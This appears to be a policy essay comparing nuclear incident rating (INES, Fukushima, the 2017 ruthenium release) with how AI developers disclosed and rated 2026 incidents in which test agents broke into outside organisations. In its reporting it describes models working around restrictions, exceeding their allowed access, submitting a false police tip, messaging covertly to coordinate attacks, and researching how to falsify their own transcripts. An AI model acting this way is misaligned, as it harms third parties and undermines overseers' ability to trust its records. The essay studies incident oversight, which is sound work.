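In September Anthropic had said it had found no other cases as severe as the four intrusions, which did not rule out less severe ones. On 9 October it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which described Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

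In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam, but the police called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

These two judgements are compatible. Anthropic was describing the harm, which was very small because the tip ended up in a spam folder, while the police were describing how long it took anyone to notice. If the tip had looked more convincing, detectives could have spent those two months following it up. A rating based only on harm leaves out the delay, and Anthropic's decision to cut off internet access suggests that it too was worried about more than the harm done so far.

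### Do early ratings err low?

NISA raised its rating three times, and Anthropic's judgement also became harsher. Neither case requires bad faith to explain it.

At Fukushima the instruments had failed, so NISA rated what it could observe, without the one score that could reach Level 7. A radioactive release also adds up over time, so a rating of the damage to date can rise as an accident continues but can never fall. A search for AI incidents is similar, because searching more transcripts can reveal more cases but cannot undo the ones already found.

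Anthropic, by contrast, had the transcripts for all three incidents by 24 July but lacked the time to analyse them. In the meantime it favoured the evidence that was easiest to read, the account of the model under investigation. That account happened to be lenient. Another model's account might have overstated what the model did, and a rater who trusted it would have rated the incident too high.

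Some first estimates err high by design. The IAEA notes that computer models of a release often use pessimistic assumptions, so it expects some provisional ratings to come down. Anthropic's automated scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, but only a handful contained a serious intrusion. Such alarms are meant to be oversensitive. A first rating errs low when the rater treats missing information as good news, and high when the rater assumes the worst.

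Two prominent cases are also poor evidence about ratings in general, because early ratings that turn out to be right attract little attention. A fair test would compare every provisional rating with the final one. For AI incidents, that would require developers to issue grades and to keep the original ones on record when they revise them.

The cases also differ in who brought about the correction. NISA revised its own rating, but the Nuclear Safety Commission had produced a separate estimate using another method, and a foreign regulator had publicly argued for a higher level weeks before. NISA would have looked foolish if it had ignored them. In the other case, only Anthropic had all the transcripts. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to start looking, but Anthropic attributes the harsher verdict to its own further analysis. It deserves credit for publishing a correction that made it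 look worse. If it had left the July version alone, outsiders would have had little evidence to challenge it beyond what Anthropic had chosen to publish.

### The case for publishing early anyway

Anthropic blames the overconfident July analysis partly on its wish to disclose quickly. Waiting until September would probably have been worse, because two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions and needed to secure their systems regardless of the models' reasoning. Other developers also needed to know to check their own tests, as Anthropic urged them to do. Anthropic itself had started looking only because OpenAI published its account.

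Publishing early also lets others criticise a first judgement. The July report described what Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 had done, so readers could see that "operational failure" was a generous description.

The mistake still had consequences. Some of Anthropic's partners were using Mythos 5 without its usual cybersecurity safeguards, and at the end of August Anthropic was still working on safety practices for them. Those partners had reason to care whether the fault lay in a few badly configured tests or in the model they were using. A regulator deciding what to ask Anthropic for would also have wanted to know.

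But most of that downside came from one conclusion that Anthropic did not need to publish on 30 July. Apart from the incident the first search had missed, nearly all the facts in the July report held up, but the interpretation did not. The IAEA's guide separates the two by calling for a prompt, factual first report and allowing the rating to come later.

Anthropic could have done the same by saying that the incidents were at least an operational failure, and that it did not yet know how far the models were also at fault. It did say that its report reflected its current understanding and that it would need to test further. But it did not give a date for its next judgement, though the IAEA expects one with any provisional rating. A date lets outsiders tell whether a developer is still investigating or has quietly settled for its first answer.

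## Why events are rated low or never reported

NISA and Anthropic both corrected their first judgements in public. But nobody can correct the rating of an event that stays secret, and an event rated just below a reporting threshold may never be reviewed again. The nuclear record has some evidence of how often this happens, though it proves less than critics of the industry sometimes suggest.

### How an event reaches the IAEA

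A country that chooses to share an event with the IAEA does so through its INES National Officer, who submits an event rating form with the level and the reasons for it. Ideally, the country shares the event within 24 hours if it reaches Level 2 or attracts international interest.

The form goes to the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE), a website that only National Officers and official contact points can use. Governments also exchange urgent warnings there during emergencies. A public site, the Nuclear Events Web-based System (NEWS), carries a subset of the same information.

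Anyone can read an event's description and level on NEWS. Only registered USIE users can see the form with the reasoning, according to ONR's *The Role of the UK International Nuclear & Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2021), the British regulator's guidance for its National Officer. According to the IAEA's 2014 guide, the public can read events from the past year but needs a National Officer's permission to see the archive. An outsider who doubts a rating therefore has little to check it against.

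Each country adds its own steps. In Britain, the plant's licensee proposes a rating. If the National Officer agrees that the event is Level 0 or 1, the process normally ends there. For a Level 2 or 3, the officer sends a draft of the form to a government department for a factual review before posting it.

NRC staff usually have 48 hours to propose a level after deciding that they can share the report, according to the agency's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) Participation* (2026). If an event at Level 0 or 1 has attracted international interest, the commissioners first get three business days to review the form. The United States is therefore unlikely to meet the 24-hour target for minor events that people abroad are already asking about.

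### What the international list leaves out

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette compiled 216 nuclear accidents and incidents from 1952 to 2014 for *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016) and found that only half had an INES score. They call the existing databases "woefully incomplete". But INES did not exist for the first 38 years of that period, and countries have since rated only some of the earlier events.

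They also point to France, where operators report about 12,000 events a year. Between 600 and 800 of these are significant for nuclear safety, yet few or none appear on the international list. The Level 2 threshold explains most of this gap. Only one French event reached Level 2 in 2022, so France could have fully met the IAEA's request that year by posting a single event. The missing events would be useful to anyone who wants to learn from minor failures, but their absence isn't evidence that France hid them.

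The IAEA also runs a restricted database called IRS, which regulators and research institutions can ask to use. It holds about 4,000 events, but only about 400 have an INES score, according to *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018). None of those scores is above Level 2. Fukushima was a Level 7, so it must be missing from IRS or unscored there.

Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues built an open database of about 900 events, mostly from official sources. Among events at power plants that they judged relevant to the safety of the reactor core, the regional shares are lopsided:

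| Region | Share of events | Share of reactor operating time |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 55% | 29% |
| North and Western Europe | 23% | 37% |
| Asia | 13% | 19% |
| Eastern Europe | 9% | 15% |

For the same amount of operating time, North America has about three times as many recorded events as Western Europe. The NRC has published tens of thousands of event reports since 1980, so researchers can find American events easily. That is a likelier explanation for the gap than North American reactors being three times as troublesome. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues warn that their coverage is better for some countries than others, and that Russia, China, Japan and India vary in how much they release. A count of events partly measures openness, so a country that reports everything will look worse than an equally safe one that doesn't.

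### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

On 2 October 2017 an Italian laboratory told an informal network of European laboratories that it had found ruthenium-106 in the air over Milan. This isotope comes from nuclear fission and is normally absent from the atmosphere. Colleagues in Austria, Norway and the Czech Republic also reported finding it the same day. Five days later the IAEA asked 43 countries for their measurements and for any known source. They sent the measurements, but none declared an accident.

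Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues, in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (2019), assembled more than 1,100 measurements of the air and about 200 of material that had settled on the ground. They ruled out several explanations:

- A reactor accident would have released many other isotopes, and the air filters showed no unusual traces of them.
- A satellite burning up, which Russian officials had suggested, would have left more ruthenium at high altitude. A station 3,105 metres up in the Austrian Alps measured less than a twentieth of the concentration at Klagenfurt, far below it.
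- Romania had the highest reading, but stations across the country detected the cloud at the same time. It was already about 600 kilometres wide, so it had come from far away.

Wind patterns suggested that the release came from the southern Urals in Russia, possibly from Mayak, a complex there that reprocesses nuclear fuel. *Atmospheric modeling and source reconstruction of radioactive ruthenium*, a French study, used a dispersion model to trace the measured ruthenium back to the same region. In *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020) then analysed the stable ruthenium on an air filter from Vienna. The isotope mix matched spent fuel from a Russian type of civilian reactor, and Mayak routinely reprocesses such fuel.

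Masson and colleagues put the ruthenium-106 release at about 250 TBq. The IAEA's multiplier for ruthenium-106 is 6, which gives 1,500 TBq of iodine-131 equivalent and makes the event a Level 5. A commission set up by a Russian institute estimated about 100 TBq, which converts to 600 TBq, still just inside Level 5. The concentrations over Europe were too low to harm anyone, but the size of the release puts the accident on the same level as Three Mile Island. When Hopp and colleagues published their study in 2020, no country had accepted responsibility for the release.

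Rosatom, the Russian state company that owns Mayak, said there had been no incidents at any of its sites. The best argument for its position came from a Russian nuclear safety official, who said that a release from Mayak would have left enormous concentrations in the soil nearby. A French campaign group took eight soil samples, none within about 16 kilometres of Mayak, and only one contained an unusual amount. Masson and colleagues concede that this is less than one might expect, but note that so few samples could easily have missed the cloud's path. There is strong evidence that the release came from the southern Urals, and somewhat weaker evidence that it came from Mayak itself.

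European countries found out about this release because radioactive material drifts across borders and they had spent decades building stations to detect it. AI has no comparable monitoring network. If an agent breaks into an organisation that doesn't notice, the evidence may exist only in the developer's records.

### The dispute over British ratings

In Britain, the argument was about events that the regulator had recorded but rated zero or left unrated. Moody (2016), in *Dozens of nuclear blunders 'ignored'*, reported in The Times that the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) had 973 such events between 2012 and 2015. They included a contractor swallowing plutonium, a reactor at Sellafield completely losing its cooling water, and a warship accidentally firing a torpedo at a nuclear submarine dock. An anonymous engineer accused ONR of playing down incidents. Sovacool, a co-author of the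 2016 study of nuclear accidents, suspected a conflict of interest. ONR drew 94% of its budget from the companies it regulated.

ONR replied that its ratings strictly followed the international guidelines and it had no conflict of interest. It said that most events were very minor and that it was "wrong to suggest that we would seek to 'downplay'" them.

Some of Moody's examples are weak. INES excludes military events, and an accidental torpedo launch that involved no radiation wouldn't belong on the scale anyway. The swallowed plutonium is a stronger example, because a worker's dose above the annual legal limit is rated at least Level 2. But Moody doesn't give the dose or say how long staff had to restore the cooling water, so a reader can't tell whether zero was the right rating.

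Moody also found that the number of faults ONR recorded had doubled since 2010, while the number of formally declared safety incidents had stayed flat. ONR had already attributed the increase to very minor events, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulator charts progress of event reporting*. The figures are consistent with either side's explanation. The total can rise while the number of serious events stays flat if plants start reporting more trivial faults, or if a regulator starts rating serious faults as trivial.

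Descriptions of the events are more useful here than counts. In 2019 ONR began a new style of report that described each of 56 safety-significant events from April 2015 to December 2017 (*Events report published*, 2019). Most had the lowest ratings, but readers could see what ONR was rating.

### Who gains from a low rating

Some countries use INES to settle how significant an event was, and the IAEA warns in its guide that this can put pressure on the operator to underrate the event and on the regulator to rate it higher than the evidence justifies. The guide doesn't explain why a regulator would overrate an event, but a regulator that the public suspects of being too close to industry has an obvious reason to look strict.

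The pressure on operators grows when ratings are used as performance indicators. Some operators publish yearly graphs of their events by level, or count events at certain levels in performance-related schemes. The IAEA says this can lead to a wrong rating or a long argument over the right one. Staff can spend a lot of time debating whether an event is a 0 or a 1, when the public mainly needs to hear that it was minor.

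Reporting thresholds also encourage low ratings. Where operators must report only events at Level 1 or above, they can avoid reporting an event by rating it Level 0. The line between Level 1 and Level 2 matters more to governments, because a Level 1 event is usually not listed internationally.

Foreign experts could challenge a low rating, but the IAEA discourages them from doing so. The French regulator publicly argued that Fukushima should be rated at a higher level than Japan had given it. Afterwards, the IAEA "strongly recommended" in its guide that other countries refrain from offering opinions on the rating of a severe accident, because only those managing the accident have the necessary details. That is often true in the first days, but the recommendation also spares a government embarrassment that might have made it correct a rating sooner.

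### Telling dishonesty from disagreement

A rating may be too low because the rater lied, because experts honestly disagree, or because the facts weren't available yet, and each of these causes leaves different evidence.

If a rating was low because facts were missing, it should change when they arrive, as it did at Fukushima. If the only cause is honest disagreement among experts, some official ratings should be too high and others too low. Independent experts could test this by rating a few hundred events again without seeing the official levels. If they found that the official ratings were mostly too low, especially just below a threshold, that would be a sign of bias. Wheatley and colleagues are well placed to run such a test because they have already assigned their own INES scores to events that had no official one.

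In France in 2022, events at Level 0 outnumbered those at Level 1 by about 8 to 1, while events at Level 1 outnumbered those at Level 2 by 148 to 1. These counts alone don't show that raters avoid Level 2, the level at which the IAEA expects a report. Nothing in the INES criteria implies that each level should be rarer than the last by the same factor, and a handful of extra events at Level 2 would have cut the second ratio sharply.

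Even a clear bias wouldn't prove dishonesty, because an engineer who trusts the plant may sincerely count one more safety layer than an outsider would. To show that someone underrated an event on purpose, investigators need evidence of what that person believed, such as internal messages or a witness. Neither the British figures nor the databases contain such evidence.

The ruthenium release comes closest to a case of concealment. Masson and colleagues suspect that it happened while a plant was making a powerful radioactive source for a physics experiment in Italy. If so, 7% to 10% of the ruthenium-106 in the fuel escaped, which would be hard for the staff to miss. But air filters can only help to locate a release, so we can't tell from them who knew about it.

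### What AI developers risk by disclosing

Developers had several reasons to hide incidents in 2026, but most of the same pressures also made it risky to be caught. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An incident report might reveal a breach that leads to a fine, but failing to send a required report is also a breach.

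The US Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations and reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, according to an October CBS News story. Such a subpoena could expose a company that called an incident minor in public while its staff called it grave in private. But a company that expects subpoenas may discourage its staff from writing down frank assessments.

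Candour can also help a company's opponents in court. In November, according to Claims Journal, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued five AI companies to stop them from developing more advanced models, citing warnings about the technology from the companies' own leaders. Anthropic filed in October to sell shares to the public. Bad news can lower the price of an offering, but investors can sue a company that leaves out something important.

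A developer that considered only its own interests would disclose an incident when:

chance of discovery × extra cost of being caught hiding it + credit for candour > cost of disclosing

OpenAI was likely to be found out, because Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion. Anthropic was much less likely to be found out, since the victims it reached had noticed nothing, but it published anyway. It may have acted on principle. OpenAI's disclosure had also made publishing less damaging, because Anthropic would not be the only developer admitting to such a failure.

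AI developers also have a reason to exaggerate incidents, because a serious one can make their models look more capable. Nuclear operators don't have this reason, since an accident doesn't help them sell electricity. When OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach unprecedented, it admitted a failure and also told customers how capable its models were.

### What developers had said about reporting

Before the breaches of 2026, the leading Western developers had said little publicly about how they would report a serious incident. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, looked for reporting frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and recorded "no information found" for all five.

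OpenAI told the institute that it had formal response plans for safety incidents, with escalation thresholds and on-call staff. It had also withdrawn an update to its GPT-4o model that made the model too flattering. But the published part of its answer is about containing an incident and doesn't mention reporting one to a regulator.

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said it had a protocol for contacting government agencies within 24 hours and had run at least one full emergency drill in the past year. Chinese law requires Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba to report illegal AI-generated content and misuse by users. The institute notes that this duty does not directly address catastrophic risks, so it may not cover an agent that escapes from a test.

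Several of the American companies were more open about what outsiders did with their models. The institute lists eight OpenAI reports on malicious use between February 2024 and October 2025, and Anthropic and Google had published similar ones. A developer can more easily publish a report about catching a criminal than one about an agent breaking out of a test, because in the second case the developer is at fault.

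Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had also agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The institute could not establish how they used the agreement. In the summer of 2026, it was OpenAI's public disclosure that led Anthropic to check its own tests.

When the IAEA asked 43 countries about the ruthenium, none admitted to being the source. Anthropic was in an easier position because it could follow OpenAI's example and present its findings as the result of its own search, while any country that admitted to the ruthenium would have been confessing alone. But this is one case involving two companies. Other developers may also have searched, and those that found nothing had little reason to announce it.

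## Having someone else confirm the rating

Someone who rates an event too low, whether from dishonesty or optimism, is unlikely to notice the mistake. Countries with nuclear power therefore have other people check the operator's proposed rating before it becomes official. In the summer of 2026, AI developers began inviting outsiders to examine their incidents, mostly on terms the developers set.

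### Three checks on a nuclear rating

The first check is inside the company. Staff who do not run the plant should rate its events, so that nobody has to grade their own mistake. The IAEA also advises each organisation to have a small number of people do the rating, so that they know the manual well and rate similar events consistently.

The regulator then agrees to the rating, even at Levels 0 and 1. This catches underrated events and also gives the regulator's staff practice. The IAEA's guide says raters become familiar with the method by using it regularly. A regulator that looked only at serious events might go years without rating one. The guide also has the National Officer review ratings of 0 and 1 and question particular ones.

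If the operator and the regulator disagree, the guide suggests that the National Officer could make the final decision. It also advises countries to avoid long arguments over a rating, particularly in public. The public then gets one clear rating but may never learn that anyone argued for a different one.

No country has to adopt these checks. The IAEA collected most of them by sending a questionnaire to countries that use INES extensively, and practice varies even among countries with large nuclear industries.

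### Britain, France and the United States

In Britain, the licensee rates the event and the National Officer has the final say. The officer is an ONR inspector, but ONR keeps the role separate from its normal regulation of nuclear sites. An inspector who doubts a plant's rating takes the concern to the officer.

When the officer wants to examine a rating in detail, they use ONR's template letter to ask the company for its original justification within two weeks. The officer then rates the event independently, with advice from ONR's specialists. If the two ratings differ, the company has seven days to object to the officer's. The officer may impose a rating, but only as a last resort, after consulting the company and the chief inspector and informing the responsible government department.

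ONR's guidance says the officer must agree to every final rating, but can in practice check ratings by periodically sampling reports. Sampling should catch a company that habitually underrates its events, but it could easily miss one badly underrated event, particularly if the company rated it 0 or 1 and so gave nobody a reason to look.

France's regulator also makes the final decision on the rating a licensee proposes. In the United States, the NRC rates events itself, so a plant has no INES level to argue down. The drawback is that there is usually no second rating.

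All three systems depend on the public trusting the regulator. The British critics of 2016 thought ONR was too close to the industry, so a National Officer who works for ONR would not have reassured them.

### Where the nuclear checks stop

The only check above the National Officer is advisory. The INES Advisory Committee, a standing group of experts convened by the IAEA, reviews every event that countries post on the public NEWS site. According to ONR, the committee tells the National Officer if it thinks a rating is wrong, but the officer decides what to do. A National Officer can also ask the committee how to interpret the manual. ONR warns that this can take a long time and helps only on "points of principle", not with a specific event.

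The committee's review also covers only what countries choose to post, so it misses most events at Levels 0 and 1. Even a higher rating does not guarantee publication. If a radioactive source goes missing in Britain, the officer rates the event, but under ONR's guidance nobody will post it internationally unless all the interested parties agree. Since Fukushima, the IAEA has also asked other countries not to second-guess the rating of a severe accident.

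The IAEA can help a country decide how to rate an event, as it did for Japan in August 2013. About 300 tonnes of highly radioactive water had leaked from a storage tank at Fukushima Daiichi. The Nuclear Regulation Authority, which had replaced NISA, first rated the leak Level 1. When the plant's owner worked out how much water had escaped, the regulator proposed Level 3. It also asked the IAEA whether Japan should rate the leak at all, because the tank held water from the clean-up of an accident already rated Level 7. The IAEA accepted that Japan could rate the leak separately, and the regulator confirmed Level 3 on 28 August.

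This was a question of principle, the kind the IAEA can answer. The IAEA had to rely on Japan's figures for the leak, and the final rating was Japan's. But the IAEA suggested that Japan explain to the public why it was rating this leak when it had not rated similar ones before. This was a fair challenge, because choosing which events to rate can mislead the public as much as choosing the wrong level. An outsider could raise it without knowing anything about the tank.

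### METR's six days at OpenAI

AI has no equivalent of the National Officer, and OpenAI chose its own reviewers after the Hugging Face breach. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. It also worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

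Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on 26 August. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth.

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions in advance:

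- which models took part
- what instructions they had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they hid their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour

OpenAI asked for the last of these. None of them is about how serious the incident was. METR's work did not cover the extent of the break-in, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. METR therefore established facts that a rater would need, but it did not confirm a rating, and OpenAI had not given one in INES's sense.

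OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages in a shared software store. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the secret codes that would prove success, but they wrongly believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained by cheating. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the grader worked, whereas OpenAI's July disclosure had described a search for the test answers.

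METR also found that agents had researched how to falsify their own records. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made one command look like another, though only in small experiments. A rater who knew only that some models had cheated on a test and broken into a company would have missed both the work on falsifying records and the scale of the cooperation. Either could justify a higher rating, because developers rely on transcripts to find out what their models have done.

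METR also estimated that about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the unreleased prototype and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol. This confirms that a released model took part, which matters for the AI Act's research exemption.

### How METR checked what OpenAI gave it

METR could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data. On its first two visits it worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out that this set was incomplete. OpenAI invited it back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. METR already had some of these.

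METR then tested how complete the new set was by picking 100 messages at random from the board and searching the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of that activity because many had small gaps. Other reviewers could use the same method wherever a developer keeps two records that should match.

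The method cannot detect a change made to both records. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the message board, and OpenAI copied the board the next day. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out.

METR described other limits. It could not question or rerun the prototype, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The transcripts were also too long for people to read in the time available, so METR gave much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen login details to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but was not confident that it would have caught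 them.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of its scope and terms. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. Unlike a nuclear regulator, METR needs an invitation to come back. This is the more worrying influence on the report, and no redaction notice can show it. METR wrote that it knew a bad experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though it stands by its conclusions.

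### A fourth incident at Anthropic

METR's agreement with Anthropic was broader. Anthropic let METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who could share confidential information. The initial term was eight weeks, but the two sides could extend it, and Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR needed.

Outside review led to the discovery of a fourth break-in before METR had reported anything. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic's staff found a set of test runs with internet access that the July search had missed. In one of them, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked outside organisations after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then began the much larger search that covered 481 million transcripts.

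Anthropic might have found the fourth incident anyway. But its July search had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant runs, and nobody had needed to show an outsider that it had found them all. Having to assemble the evidence for someone else can expose gaps that a developer has stopped looking for.

If the initial eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement on 9 September, they would have ended in early November. As of early December, METR appears not to have published its findings on the four incidents, so outsiders have yet to confirm the harsher judgement Anthropic made in September.

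### Access without a veto

Anthropic has since given METR more permanent access. On 15 October, it said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. However, EconoTimes notes in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that Anthropic can still require the team to redact certain sensitive findings.

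The old terms gave Anthropic more control. It could have blocked *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined how Anthropic had assessed the danger from its models. Anthropic made no redactions, but the reviewers had seen only the internal version of the report.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered to its findings, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.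 They are in a similar position to someone who sees an INES level on the public site but not the form that justifies it.

A developer that can veto publication of a reviewer's findings can hide that the reviewer disagreed. If it can only redact them, it has to disclose the disagreement, but it may be able to remove the facts that would persuade anyone else.

### When the reviewer disagrees

METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports, in which the company assesses how dangerous its models are, come closer to confirming a rating than METR's incident investigations do. In its February report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report in May and found that it did not adequately support the conclusion.

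Much of Anthropic's case rested on a survey about how its models were used. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. But it agreed that the risk was very low because other evidence, including its own tests, suggested that the model could not do the research in question.

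A reviewer who checks only whether the final rating is right would have approved the report and missed the faulty reasoning, which might lead to the wrong answer next time. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public version, and METR published both its original review and an updated one so readers could see what Anthropic had first submitted.

The two disagreed more directly over the August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepted that the risk of catastrophe was low, but METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold by 15 July. This is much like an argument about whether an event is a Level 0 or a Level 1. In Britain, the National Officer could settle such an argument by imposing a level, whereas METR can only publish its opinion.

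*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also questions METR's independence, quoting METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An auditor who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside.

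Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the new terms. METR has also been willing to criticise Anthropic in print, which counts against the idea that METR's involvement is just for show. The point about authority is harder to answer, since the NRC's resident inspectors have a legal right to be at a plant, while METR's staff are at Anthropic because Anthropic let them in.

### What governments can check

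The UK's AI Security Institute was in a better position when it tested Claude Mythos 5, because it ran the test and had the transcripts. It counted unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on 23 October, alongside an independent report on the institute's website. The public could therefore compare the developer's account of the incident with an independent one.

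But the institute also had a stake in whether people blamed the model or the test, because it had chosen to connect the test to the internet, a practice it has since stopped. Independent confirmation of that incident would have to come from someone who had neither built the model nor run the test.

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets its AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when there is not enough information to tell whether the company is complying with the law, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientific advisers. The Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a company that refuses access and can order measures to reduce a risk or restrict the model's availability.

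As far as is publicly known, the Commission has so far only sent requests for information about the summer's breaches. An evaluation would help it learn what a model can do, but it would still need the developer's transcripts to learn what the model did in July. It might also have no right to examine the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never released it. The Act has no severity scale, so the Commission could decide that a company should have reported an incident but could not correct the incident's severity rating.

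| Check | Who chose the reviewer? | Who held the evidence? | Who could publish? | Could the finding bind the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's National Officer | The regulator, with the government's agreement | Mainly the licensee | The officer, after a government review | Yes |
| METR on the Hugging Face breach | OpenAI | OpenAI | METR, with redactions by OpenAI | No |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, with some redactions by Anthropic | No |
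| The UK institute's own test | The institute ran it | The institute | The institute | No |
| An evaluation by the Commission | The Commission | The developer, which must give access to the model | The Commission, within confidentiality rules | Yes, subject to the courts |

Even in Britain, the company holds most of the evidence. The important difference from AI is that a nuclear licensee cannot choose its National Officer or ignore the officer's answer. OpenAI and Anthropic deserve credit for opening their records, but another developer could refuse or pick a more lenient reviewer. Anthropic says that companies signing a White House accord have pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge would make it harder to refuse a review, but the company would still choose the reviewer.

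### Do outsiders know enough?

A developer could object that outsiders do not understand its systems well enough to rate an incident. The IAEA's compromise between knowledge and trust partly answers this objection, because the operator proposes a level and the regulator only has to decide whether to agree.

Operators do not always know the most. Many British companies that transport radioactive material lack the technical skill to rate an event, so ONR does it for them. In AI, a company that has built a product on another developer's model may have to report an incident, even though the developer usually knows far more about the model.

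For events like those of 2026, the developer's advantage over outsiders also looks smaller than a plant operator's. OpenAI's understanding of the Hugging Face attack was still changing while METR was there. Insiders and outsiders both had more transcripts than they could read, and used AI models to do much of the reading. Anthropic's staff had full access in July and still reached a conclusion that they later withdrew. METR noticed that a missing survey answer did not mean "no", which did not require knowing how Claude works.

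The objection is stronger when the rating depends on how a model was trained. METR's investigation at OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, and OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained and used the prototype. Without that information, an outsider would struggle to judge whether the same fault is likely to appear in the next model. A few days of access does not solve this, but months of working inside the company might.

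Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Reviewers need the model to repeat a test, but in the Hugging Face case METR could not use the one that did most of the damage. Locking that model away was a sensible precaution, but a developer could keep such a model in a secure facility with no outside connection and let reviewers rerun the incident there.

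Outside reviewers also need practice at rating incidents. France's regulator deals with more than a thousand events a year, nearly all of them minor. METR has investigated only a handful of AI incidents, each on different terms. If one body reviewed every escape from a test environment, including the harmless ones, its staff would soon have seen more escapes than any single developer's employees.

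## Fixed triggers that do not depend on the developer's judgement

An outside body could review every escape from a test environment only if developers had to report every escape. American nuclear plants have a similar duty. The law lists conditions that the operator must report, each with a deadline, and most must be reported regardless of how serious the operator thinks the event was.

### What an American nuclear plant must report

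The list is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*. These are some of its entries:

| Deadline | What the operator must report |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | It has declared an emergency, or has departed from the plant's operating limits to deal with one |
| 4 hours | The operating limits have forced a shutdown, the protection system has shut down a running reactor, or the company plans a news release about a safety event |
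| 8 hours | A fault could have kept safety systems from shutting down or cooling the reactor, a contaminated person needs treatment at an outside hospital, or the control room has lost a large part of its instruments |

An automatic shutdown in which every safety system works is normally rated Level 0 on INES, but the operator must still tell the NRC within four hours. Because of the entry about news releases, an operator that thinks an event is worth explaining to the public cannot also claim that it was too minor to report to the regulator.

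After the first call, the operator must immediately report anything that makes the plant less safe and any plant behaviour it does not understand. A similar duty to report unexplained behaviour would suit AI developers, who often cannot explain at first why a model acted as it did.

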